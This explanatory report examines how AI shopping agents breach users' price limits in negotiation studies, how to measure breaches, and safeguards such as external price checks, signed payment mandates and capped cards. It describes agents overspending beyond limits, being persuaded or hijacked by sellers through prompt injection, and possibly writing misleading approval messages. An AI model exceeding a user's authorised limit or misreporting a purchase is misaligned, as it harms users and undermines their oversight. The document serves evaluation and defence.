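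Both studies count a breach against an agent only when the deal breaks that agent's own limit. If the buyer's limit is $450 and the seller's is $480, no price satisfies both. A sale at $440 breaches only the seller's limit, one at $465 breaches both, and one at $490 breaches only the buyer's. In the tournament of Bergemann and colleagues, o3 got sellers to breach their limits about 5 percent of the time, so a test that blamed the buyer for every deal in such cases would give o3 a breach rate of about 5 percent.

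### A judge that reads messages, or offers that bind

GPT-4o, the judge in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, saw only the latest message from each side. Suppose the shop asks $465 and the buyer answers, "OK, let's do it at $450." If GPT-4o mistakes this for an acceptance, the software records a sale at $465, and the buyer appears to have broken its limit when it had not. The study reports no check of how often GPT-4o judged correctly.

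If the judge wrongly records that the agent accepted an offer, the error looks like a breach only when the seller's latest price is above the budget. This is common at low budgets and rare at high ones, where the same error would look like an ordinary purchase. Judging errors could therefore explain why the results show no breaches at the two highest budgets and more as the budget falls. The absence of breaches at high budgets is not evidence that the judge was accurate.

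Even a low error rate could produce many false breaches. Suppose GPT-4o misclassified one in every 200 buyer messages as an acceptance, and a typical negotiation at the two lowest budgets lasted ten rounds with the price above the budget throughout. About 5 percent of those 900 negotiations, or 44, would end in a false breach, compared with the 61 breaches recorded for o3.

The same judge recorded only about eight breaches for GPT-4o-mini, so a constant error rate can't explain both numbers. GPT-4o-mini may have written clearer refusals or left the negotiations sooner, which would have given the judge fewer chances to make mistakes, but nobody has checked.

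Bergemann and colleagues avoid the problem by having agents submit and accept offers through commands. Their method can undercount breaches instead, because chat messages have no effect on the outcome. An agent could write "fine, $465 works for us" without submitting the offer, and the simulator would record no breach, even though a real seller might hold the user to that message. So 2.73 percent may be too high and 0.10 percent too low.

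The instructions also differ. Bergemann and colleagues require the agent to compare each price with its limit before deciding, while Zhu and colleagues forbid overspending but do not require this check. The check probably helps, but it should help o3 less than GPT-4.1, because o3 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem privately before it answers. Yet o3's published overspending rate is 27 times lower in the experiment with the check, while GPT-4.1's is 11 times lower. This suggests that the method of recording deals matters more than the check, but the evidence is weak because the products, opponents and number of rounds also differed.

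An experiment could separate the effect of using free text or commands from the effect of the check by running all four combinations with the same products, limits and sellers. Reading the transcripts of o3's 61 recorded breaches would be quicker and might be enough. If a model judges the negotiations, people should read every breach it records and a random sample of the negotiations where it records none.

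### What a test should report

Suppose an agent with a $450 limit attempts 1,000 purchases, of which 800 are feasible and 200 are no-deal cases. In the feasible cases, it makes 700 purchases, all within the limit, and walks away from 60 sellers who would have sold at an acceptable price. In the no-deal cases, it buys nine cameras at $465 and one at $900, offers more than $450 to 20 other sellers, who refuse, and walks away from 150 without offering more than $450. The remaining negotiations run out of rounds.

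| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches per negotiation | 10 ÷ 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Breaches per deal | 10 ÷ 710 | 1.4% |
| Breaches per no-deal case | 10 ÷ 200 | 5.0% |
| Negotiations with a refused breaching offer | 20 ÷ 1,000 | 2.0% |
| Typical excess, as a share of the limit | $15 ÷ $450 | 3.3% |
| Largest excess, as a share of the limit | $450 ÷ $450 | 100% |
| Expected excess per task | $585 ÷ 1,000 | $0.59 |
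| Correct walk-aways | 150 ÷ 200 | 75% |
| Mistaken walk-aways | 60 ÷ 800 | 7.5% |

Breaches per deal is the rate a user would find by checking their receipts. Breaches per no-deal case is better for comparing agents because it measures how often they breach the limit when they should refuse. Tests should state the denominator next to whichever rate they report. Zhu and colleagues describe their overpayment rate as a share of successful deals, and one of their formulas divides by the number of deals, but the formula in their summary table divides by all negotiations.

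A test should separately report offers that break the limit but are refused. The critical violation rate in *TERMS-Bench* includes these offers but doesn't reflect how many there are or how far they go past the limit, so a test should also report the size of the excess. For a buyer with limit *b* who pays *p*, the excess as a share of the limit is (*p* − *b*) ÷ *b*. For a seller with limit *s* who sells at *p*, it is (*s* − *p*) ÷ *s*.

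The expected excess combines how often an agent breaches with how much each breach costs:

expected excess per task = total of max(0, *p* − *b*) over all deals ÷ number of tasks

The "max" counts every purchase within the limit as zero, so good bargains can't cancel out breaches. The average gain that Bergemann and colleagues define for no-deal cases doesn't prevent this. o3 could gain in such a case by buying from a seller that went below its own limit, which would offset any loss from o3's own breaches.

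The average overspend in dollars also depends heavily on what the agent is buying. Going 1 percent over a $1 million limit on a house costs $10,000, about as much as going $15 over on each of 667 cameras. A test with mixed goods, such as the one by Zhu and colleagues, should report the excess both in dollars and as a percentage of the limit.

Evaluations should report the two walk-away figures together, because an agent that always leaves would score 100 percent on correct walk-aways. Some counterparts should also never walk out first, so that the agent has the chance to leave. In *TERMS-Bench*, the counterpart program often walked out first.

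### How easy cases hide breaches

The agent in this example breached in 5 percent of no-deal cases and never in a feasible one. Its breach rate per negotiation depends entirely on how many no-deal cases the tester includes:

| Share of no-deal cases in the test | Breaches per negotiation |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 0.25% |
| 1% | 0.05% |

If an agent breaches the limit in 5 percent of no-deal cases, its developer could cut the published rate from 2.5 to 0.05 percent without changing the agent, by reducing the share of no-deal cases in the test from half to one in a hundred. The mix of cases can also make the better of two agents look worse. An agent that breaches in 2 percent of no-deal cases scores 1.0 percent on a test where half the cases are no-deal, while the agent that breaches in 5 percent scores 0.25 percent on a test where one case in twenty is.

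No-deal cases make up a fifth of the negotiations in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, and a third in both of the others. Those shares are choices by the researchers, and it isn't known how often a real shopper's limit is below anything the seller would accept. With separate rates for the two kinds of case, a firm can apply its own mix:

overall rate = share feasible × feasible rate + share no-deal × no-deal rate

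A firm that expects one no-deal case in ten would estimate the example agent's rate at 0.5 percent. The estimate would be better if the test also grouped the feasible cases by the width of the bargaining range. A $420 limit with a seller who needs exactly $420 is technically feasible, but it is much closer to a no-deal case than a $600 limit with the same seller.

### What a clean record can prove

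Twelve of the thirteen models in *TERMS-Bench* closed no deals in their 600 no-deal cases. Zhang and colleagues print each of these results as 0.00 ± 0.00, with the second number giving the margin of error at 95 percent confidence. Their margins match the usual textbook formula:

margin = 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*) ÷ *n*)

Here *r* is the observed rate and *n* the number of cases. When *r* is zero, the margin is zero even after a single case, so the formula is useless for a model with no bad deals. It isn't much better for a model with one. For Qwen3.6-Plus, the model that made one bad deal, the formula gives 0.17 ± 0.33 percent, a range that includes negative rates.

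A more useful approach is to ask how high the true rate could be without making a clean record very surprising. If an agent breaches with probability *r* in each case, independently of the others, its chance of getting through *n* cases cleanly is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for *r* gives

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*

If an agent stays within the limit in all 600 no-deal cases, its true breach rate could still be as high as about 0.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. An agent that breaches in one no-deal case out of 200 would pass all 600 about one time in twenty. The true rate may well be lower, or even zero.

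| Clean no-deal cases | Highest rate still plausible | Breaches that rate would cause in a million no-deal cases |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 5,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

If a shopping service handled a million attempted purchases and one in ten was a no-deal case, a breach rate of 0.5 percent in those cases would mean about 500 breaches, assuming none occurred when a deal was feasible. At $15 each, they would cost users $7,500. That may be tolerable for cameras, but a firm that buys machinery would want a much tighter bound on the rate, and making the bound ten times tighter takes ten times as many tests.

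By the same reasoning, luck doesn't explain the gap between o3's two scores. One breach in 1,000 no-deal cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.5 percent, far below the other score of 2.73 percent.

All of this assumes that the cases are independent, and they often aren't. Gemini-2.5-Pro had no breaches as a buyer in the 1,000 no-deal cases that Bergemann and colleagues gave it, which suggests a bound of 0.3 percent. But those cases consist of 200 listings, each with the same five sellers. If something about a listing confuses the agent, it may fail with several sellers at once. A standard correction is

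effective number of cases = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *m* is the number of cases per scenario and *ρ* measures how closely their outcomes go together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always the same). With *ρ* at 0.5, the 1,000 cases are worth 333 and the bound rises to 0.9 percent. With *ρ* at 1 they are worth only 200, and the bound is 1.5 percent. Running one scenario many times at the lowest randomness setting would push *ρ* close to 1, so most of the extra runs would add nothing.

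The bound also applies only to the kinds of counterpart in the test. As a seller, GPT-4.1 had zero no-deal breaches against four of the five buyers. Those results alone would put its no-deal breach rate below 0.4 percent, but its rate against o3 was 11.5 percent. More cases with the same four buyers would have lowered the bound and made it more misleading.

### A stronger test

A better test would put the agent under several kinds of strain and pair each negotiation with a control that removes the strain but keeps the product and both sides' limits. Each condition below could use the $450 camera:

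| Condition | Version with strain | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Late fees | Shop agrees to $445, then adds $20 for shipping | Shop includes shipping in every price |
| Several items | $600 in total for a camera and a lens from different sellers | Separate limits that add up to $600 |
| Long exchange | 50 rounds, with the limit stated once at the start | Five rounds |
| Persuasion | Seller tries to argue the agent past its limit | Seller sends plain price messages |
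| Changed limit | User lowers the limit to $400 halfway through | Limit is $400 from the start |

Existing benchmarks cover parts of this. *ComboShoppingBench* counts delivery fees and sets one budget for a whole basket, and *MemoryArena* also has a shared budget, but neither includes a seller who bargains over the price. The agent instructions in *RealWorldShop* cover users who change their constraints, but again no seller makes an offer. Zhu and colleagues allow 30 rounds but don't compare long and short versions of the same negotiation. Menon and colleagues' goal-drift simulations include both long tasks and changed instructions, but the agent manages stocks.

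Neither the tournament of Bergemann and colleagues nor *TERMS-Bench* has a counterpart that sets out to persuade the agent to go past its limit. *TERMS-Bench* would still suit a paired test of persuasion, because the wording of the counterpart program's messages doesn't affect its prices. Researchers could have one model write plain messages and another write the most persuasive ones it can, while keeping the program's rules and random draws the same for both.

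Suppose the agent goes through 1,000 such pairs. It breaches the limit in 30 negotiations with the persuasive seller and 8 with the plain one, including 5 pairs in which it breaches with both. That leaves 25 pairs in which it breaches only with the persuasive seller and 3 in which it breaches only with the plain one. If persuasion made no difference, those 28 pairs should split about evenly, and a split as lopsided as 25 to 3 would occur less than one time in 10,000. If the agent had breached about equally often with both sellers, the tester would have to look for a cause other than persuasion.

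Fees can be added late in a negotiation, so the test should score the total payable. When one limit covers several items, the test should also record the point at which the agent could no longer buy them all within that limit. For example, if the limit for a camera and a lens is $600, an agent that pays $445 for the camera has $155 left. If no lens costs less than $180, the agent should stop and ask the user, even though the camera seemed like a good buy.

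Testing a changed limit requires rules that let an agent withdraw an offer. *TERMS-Bench* doesn't allow a buyer to lower its bid, so an agent that had offered $430 before the user cut the limit to $400 could comply only by leaving. The tester should score each offer against the limit in force when the agent made it. In some cases the user should raise the limit, and in others the seller should falsely claim that the user raised it. If an agent believes the false claim and pays $465, it has breached its limit, even though the same price would be allowed after a real increase to that amount.

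In the long exchange, the seller should keep talking until the rounds run out, and the software shouldn't repeat the limit. *TERMS-Bench* meets neither condition, so it is too easy a test.

To bring the plausible breach rate down to 0.1 percent in each condition, the agent would need 3,000 clean no-deal cases with strain, plus 3,000 controls. Five conditions would take 30,000 negotiations, twice as many as in the tournament of Bergemann and colleagues. That total excludes the feasible cases needed to catch an agent that refuses everything. Even with a catalogue as large as theirs, which has 2,332 products, some products would have to repeat within each condition. Testers should use persuasive messages from several models, including some that the agent's developer has never used for testing, and report the breach rate against each model.

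## Ways to stop an agent from exceeding the limit

The simplest safeguard is a program outside the model that checks every binding offer and acceptance against the user's limit before it reaches the counterpart. Ordinary software can compare two numbers correctly every time, whereas testing an agent can only show that its breach rate is probably below some figure.

### A price check outside the model

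Whenever the model tries to make or accept an offer, the program does the following:

1. Read the price from a structured field, not from the wording of a message.
2. Add tax, shipping and any other fees the buyer must pay.
3. Subtract money already spent or promised from the user's budget.
4. Compare the total cost with what remains, and with any separate limit on the item.
5. Let the offer through if it fits, block it if it doesn't, and ask the user if a cost is missing or the user might want to raise the limit.

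Suppose a user allows $600 for a camera and a lens, with no more than $450 of it for the camera. The agent finds them at different shops:

| | Camera | Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $420.00 | $135.00 |
| Tax at 5 percent | $21.00 | $6.75 |
| Shipping | $9.00 | $12.00 |
| Total cost | $450.00 | $153.75 |
| Budget left before the purchase | $600.00 | $150.00 |
| Result | Pass | Ask the user |

The two listed prices add up to $555, so an agent that ignored tax and shipping would calculate that it was $45 under the limit. Tax and shipping bring the total to $603.75.

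The question about the lens comes rather late, because the user already owns the camera. If the program had the price of the cheapest suitable lens on file, $153.75, it could set that amount aside first. That would leave $446.25 for the camera, and the user would be asked about the lens before buying anything.

Open offers are promised money, so each one should count against the budget until it expires or the shop refuses it. Otherwise, an agent that offers $440 to two shops at once may end up buying two cameras. Dakota's *Get a mandate's remaining budget (BETA)*, a payments company's documentation for an early-access feature, describes a similar calculation that subtracts scheduled payments as well as past ones. It warns that without this, an over-budget payment may fail only on its due date, days later, and leave the payee unpaid.

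This kind of check would have prevented all 103 breaches in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, where the limit and the offer are both plain numbers. It would be harder to add to Zhu and colleagues' experiment, where agents bargained in free text, because the check would be only as reliable as the method used to extract the price from the text.

Even with structured offers, the agent can write "$465 works for us" in an ordinary message. One precaution is to tell the seller at the start that only formal offers count, and to have the program hold back any message that sounds like an acceptance. This is better than blocking every message that mentions a price above the limit, which would also block "I can't pay $480".

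Terms other than price need their own fields. In *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the later version of *AgenticPay*, each message carries a structured contract that lists terms such as delivery time and returns along with the price. A deal is valid only if neither side loses by it once those terms are given a value in money. If a user would pay $450 for a camera today and $3 less for each day of waiting, the most they should pay with five-day delivery is $435. Few shoppers will put a price on every term, so a practical check would prompt the user about any term it has no rule for, such as a warranty that renews each year.

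The program also needs to start with the right limit. *A Novel Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Payments Using LLMs* (Chua, Huang and Wang, 2026), from research led by Mastercard, describes a simulated payment system that stores card details in program variables so that no model has to repeat them. The software verifies a card number's check digit before storing the number. A price limit has no check digit, so the program couldn't detect that $450 had been stored as $540, and the user should confirm the stored figure.

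Their results also show that this kind of storage doesn't ensure that a request is handled correctly, because the models still decided which task to start. GPT-4.1 handled all 250 payment requests correctly, while Qwen3-32B handled 39.6 percent and Llama-3.1-8B 4 percent. None of the requests tested a price limit, but the same division applies to one, so the software can protect the number while the model still buys the wrong thing or nothing at all.

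### Letting a program choose the price

A developer can go further and stop the model from choosing prices at all. He et al. (2018) did this for bargaining over Craigslist items. One part of their system chose the next move, such as an offer of $50, and a separate part turned it into a sentence. The system predated large language models and used templates for its sentences.

Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs*, applied the idea to chatbots by having a fixed program generate the buyer's offers and a language model write the messages around them. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal rose from 26.67 to 88.88 percent, and the buyers' profits rose about tenfold. Both figures measure bargaining performance, and the models were poor buyers to begin with.

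A price program can keep to the limit by design. For example, it could start at $380 and close a fifth of the gap to the $450 limit in each round, offering $394, $405.20 and then $414.16. The offers approach $450 but never pass it, whatever the seller writes.

Newer models have weakened the case for such simple programs. Based on the *TERMS-Bench* results, a user who chose the best fixed-concession program over Claude Opus 4.6 would give up about $9 of a $30 bargaining range. Letting a good model propose the price and then checking it against the user's limit protects equally well against a breach, without that loss.

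Separating the two jobs still has some advantages. A seller's story about a sick relative can't raise an offer that a formula has already set, and a model that doesn't have the formula can't reveal the next price. Bergemann and colleagues also mention FishBargain, a 2025 system that reads prices, plans a move and writes a message in separate steps. Its developers tried it with real sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand market.

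The writing model can still put $465 in a message when the program chose $435, or promise to take a $40 bag as well. The software should compare the numbers in each message with the chosen offer, and the seller should be able to accept only the structured version of the offer.

### Keeping the limit from the model

A model can't disclose a limit it was never given. For example, the program can hold the user's real limit of $450 and give the model a lower working limit of $430. If the model reveals the $430 limit to a seller who would take $420, the seller may hold out for $430, but the user still pays $20 less than the real limit.

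The drawback is that if a seller needs $440, the agent leaves at $430 and the user misses a deal worth $10. The program could instead raise the working limit each time the seller refuses, first to $440 and then to $450. But a shop that deals with thousands of such agents would soon learn that the first "final" offer isn't final, and would wait for a higher one.

The other way is to withhold the limit from the model. The model bargains for the lowest price it can get, and the program only allows or blocks each offer. This also stops the model from anchoring on the limit, if it was doing so. However, the model could find the limit by trial and error. If the limit is between $400 and $500, the model can find it to the nearest dollar in about seven offers by halving the range each time. The program should therefore end the talks after a set number of blocked offers.

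A model that doesn't have the limit also can't tell when to walk away, so the program has to decide that too. The program could end the negotiation after a set number of rounds without an acceptable price, or when the seller repeats a price above the limit.

How much a user gains by withholding the limit is uncertain, because disclosing it didn't always hurt buyers in the experiments. Withholding it makes most sense when the limit is above the list price.

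### Signed mandates and capped payments

A developer's check protects the user only if the developer builds it properly. Payment companies can check the limit again, in software that the agent doesn't control.

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It relies on mandates with cryptographic signatures, which make any alteration detectable. If the user is present, they see the final purchase and approve it. If not, they sign an "open" mandate beforehand, listing their conditions. The agent later attaches a "closed" mandate for one specific purchase, and other companies' software compares the two.

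In the documentation's example, a user authorises one pair of limited-edition shoes from one shop for up to $200, and the mandate expires after an hour. The agent finds the shoes at $199, within the cap. If the price were $201, the credential provider (the company that supplies the card details) would have to return an error and withhold the card details. The shop separately checks that the items match the user's list, so a $60 warranty added as an extra item would fail even if the total were under the cap.

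AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires all these checks to run in ordinary code and the user to sign on a screen that no language model controls. It treats the agent as a possible attacker because its designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which hostile text gives a model new instructions. The cap is therefore meant to hold even if a seller takes over the agent completely.

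The user's limit should be checked against the final total. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a common format for shops and shopping agents, the shop signs a checkout record that, according to AP2, includes tax and shipping. A $445 camera with $20 of shipping would fail the payment check because the total would be $465. A user who approves purchases in person would also see the shop's real price, which protects against invented prices like the ones Meta employees reported from Muse.

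An agent can still overspend under a mandate in several ways. The agent drafts the mandate, so it could write $540 where the user said $450, and the user would have to notice before signing. The documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the cap as a whole number of cents and writes $200 as 20000 in the shoe example, but a shorter example gives a maximum of 100.50, which appears to be in dollars. A developer who followed the shorter example and entered 450 for a $450 camera would cap the payment at $4.50. If the agent correctly entered 45000 but the checking software expected dollars, the cap would be $45,000.

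The agent could also use one mandate twice. Suppose the user allows $450 for a camera from either of two shops, and the agent buys one from each at $440. Each purchase is within the cap, but the user has spent $880. Under AP2, the agent is not supposed to attempt a second purchase until it has a receipt showing that the first one failed. Credential providers and networks may reject overlapping purchases, but don't have to. Because AP2 treats the agent as a possible attacker, a rule for the agent is weak protection, and the optional check by providers and networks matters more.

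For repeated purchases, AP2's *Payment Mandate* includes a running budget, which limits the total of all payments. After a $450 payment for the camera, a $600 budget would block a $153.75 payment for the lens. But the item list must match a single checkout, because AP2 doesn't yet support splitting the list between shops. A user who wants a camera from one shop and a lens from another would apparently need two mandates with fixed caps, or one mandate without an item list.

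A mandate can disclose the user's limit to the shop. The company that processes the payment checks the user's conditions, and AP2 lets a shop process its own payments, so a shop that does this could see the $450 cap. The price is already settled by then, but the shop could keep the figure for the user's next purchase.

A single-use card number with a spending cap is a simpler version of the same protection. Some banks and card services issue virtual cards that decline any charge above a set amount or stop working after one purchase. With a $450 cap, a $465 charge fails, and so does a second charge for another camera. However, the card doesn't check whether the agent is buying the right item, and some businesses, such as hotels, can charge more than the amount they first authorised.

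Visa and Mastercard each announced a programme in April 2025 that gives an agent a token in place of the real card number. Visa said cardholders would be able to set spending limits for their agents. An agent can still overpay for a single camera while staying within a monthly limit, so the user needs a cap for each purchase. Visa's later Trusted Agent Protocol helps shops recognise legitimate agents, but a legitimate agent can still overspend.

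Capped virtual cards are the easiest of these controls for an ordinary shopper to use now, because the shop only has to accept cards. AP2 is at version 0.2, and its development is moving to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. According to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, mandates are an optional extension that works only when both the shop and the shopping platform support it. Sample code and a published specification don't show that a particular shop checks mandates, so a user should find out whether it does before relying on one.

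Payment controls cannot undo a promise the agent makes before payment. A $0 cap on Sebastian Heyneman's card would not have stopped his agent from promising a fee for the Davos slot, but a price check on the agent's outgoing commitments might have.

### A record of the accepted terms

The American Arbitration Association and the technology company Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol in June 2026 to deal with disputes about what an agent accepted. According to the association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, the agent retrieves the seller's terms and compares them with a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. The software records that fingerprint with the payment, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. In a dispute, anyone can recalculate the fingerprint and confirm which terms applied.

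This record would help a user whose $40 protection plan turned out to renew every year, if the terms the agent accepted didn't mention renewal. It would help less if the agent paid $465 despite a $450 limit, because the protocol records the terms of the deal but not the user's instructions. The record could even help the shop prove that the agent accepted the price. An AP2 mandate is better evidence in that case because it contains the limit the user signed.

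Published accounts disagree on whether the Legal Context Protocol can stop a purchase. PYMNTS, a payments news site, reports that it halts high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person signs off. The American Arbitration Association says it doesn't block or slow a deal. A pre-launch version of the protocol probably explains the difference. For deals that need a signed acceptance, it recommends that the buyer's own software require human review above a chosen amount. That software would halt the purchase, and a buyer who doesn't install any gets only the record.

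In one example from Legal Context Protocol, the agent may sign for less than $10,000 and a person must approve anything above that. This threshold suits a firm worried about large contracts, but it would let an agent buy a $465 camera when the user's limit was $450. It would also allow two $6,000 contracts unless the software added them together.

The specification and sample software are free to use, and the founding contributors include Google and IBM. This is evidence of support, but it gives little indication of how many purchases have such a record.

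### Instructions and training

The easiest measure is to tell the agent to write out its limit, add up the full cost and compare the two before each offer. Bergemann and colleagues' agents had similar instructions and rarely breached their limits, although nobody has run the same negotiations without those instructions. In *TERMS-Bench*, agents were constantly reminded of the limit but still made some offers that breached it. Instructions are worth including, but a firm shouldn't rely on them alone.

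Training can change a model's tendency to exceed the limit, but only the model's developer, or someone with an open model, can do it. Bergemann and colleagues propose changing their own method by penalising each breach, using a wider range of opponents, and training the model to respect its limit before training it to maximise its gain.

The penalty would make selling at a loss score lower than walking away. Both scored 1.5 under the original method, but with a penalty of 0.5, selling at a loss would score 1.0. If the agent walks away in four of its eight attempts at a case and sells at a loss in the other four, the average score is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.25. Each walk-away then gets an advantage of about +1 and each sale at a loss about −1.

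If the attempts don't differ in other ways, making the penalty larger has no effect in these cases, because the method divides by the standard deviation. A penalty of 0.1, for example, would produce the same advantages. The mix of cases probably matters more, since feasible cases push the model towards selling and no-deal cases push it towards leaving.

A penalty also has no effect when all eight attempts end in a breach, because their scores are still equal. As breaches become rarer, the penalty affects fewer groups. With a breach rate of 5 percent, about 34 percent of groups of eight contain at least one breach, but at 0.5 percent, only about 4 percent do. Training can therefore make breaches rare, but it is unlikely to eliminate them.

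Training against more varied opponents could help, because the Qwen models trained only against GPT-4.1, and nearly all the sellers' no-deal breaches came against o3. A model that has learned to refuse one buyer may give in to another. In the proposed schedule, a later stage can undo what an earlier one taught, as reinforcement learning appears to have done after imitation. Keeping the breach penalty in every stage would be a sensible precaution.

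Bergemann and colleagues haven't tested these changes. A good test would count missed deals as well as breaches, because a model can avoid every penalty by refusing to trade.

### Which failures remain

| Measure | Breach | Overpaying within the limit | Disclosing the limit | Haggling without end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External price check | Stops it for formal offers | No effect | No effect | No effect |
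| Program sets prices | Stops it for formal offers | Depends on the program | Reduces it if the model lacks the limit | Stops it if the program can leave |
| Withheld limit | No protection alone | May reduce it | Stops the model revealing it directly | May make it worse |
| Mandate or capped card | Stops the payment, not the promise | No effect | A mandate may reveal it | No effect |
| Record of terms | Gives evidence afterwards | No effect | No effect | No effect |
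| Instructions | May reduce it | May reduce it | May reduce it | May reduce it |
| Training | May reduce it | May reduce it | Untested | May reduce it |

Overpaying within the limit is the hardest failure to prevent, because software has no access to the lowest price a seller would accept. It can still catch the worst cases by comparing the offer with a second price. A program that capped offers at the list price or the limit, whichever was lower, would have stopped Zhu and colleagues' buyers from paying more than the list price. With several shops, the program could also refuse to pay $449 while another shop offers the same camera for $430. Neither rule would have brought a single seller down from $449 to $425, which takes good bargaining.

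### When to ask the user

If an agent asks for approval before every purchase, a user who reads the requests can reject any that exceed the limit. But an agent that needs approval every time doesn't save the user much effort, and the user may start approving requests without reading them. People pay less attention to computer security warnings they have seen many times, and the same may well happen with purchase approvals.

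Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 purchases a month for a firm, and ten of them exceed a limit. If the agent asks an employee about all 1,000, the employee has to spot those ten among 990 ordinary requests. Letting the price check handle the ordinary requests, so that the employee sees only the ten, takes far less work and probably catches more mistakes, provided the check is sound.

Price alone is a poor guide to what needs approval. In an example from PYMNTS, an agent with a $3,000 holiday budget could choose a non-refundable fare, add travel insurance and split the trip into several charges without asking again. An agent should ask before making a purchase that the user can't cancel, even a cheap one. It should also ask before accepting recurring charges or costs that the shop hasn't stated, and before making promises outside the payment system. PYMNTS reports that only 23 percent of American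 consumers trust AI to handle payments, so many people may prefer to approve everything at first and loosen the rules later.

The program should write the approval request, using the shop's own total. A message such as "The camera costs $465 with shipping, $15 above your limit" lets the user decide in a few seconds. If the model wrote the message, it might describe the same purchase as a great deal at $445, or leave out the limit.

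Approvals can also weaken the limit. If a user agrees to an extra $15 every time, the real limit is $465, and a shop that serves many such users may learn to ask for that much. The agent may also bargain less hard if it can ask the user to approve a higher price. Letting the agent ask only once per negotiation, and only after the seller has refused the highest permitted offer, would reduce both problems.

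Users won't always answer before an offer expires, so the program should refuse by default. A user who said they wouldn't pay more than $450 loses nothing they wanted when the agent refuses a $465 camera. But if the shipping fee on a $425 camera is unknown, refusing could make the user miss a purchase they wanted, so the agent should ask the shop about the fee before asking the user.
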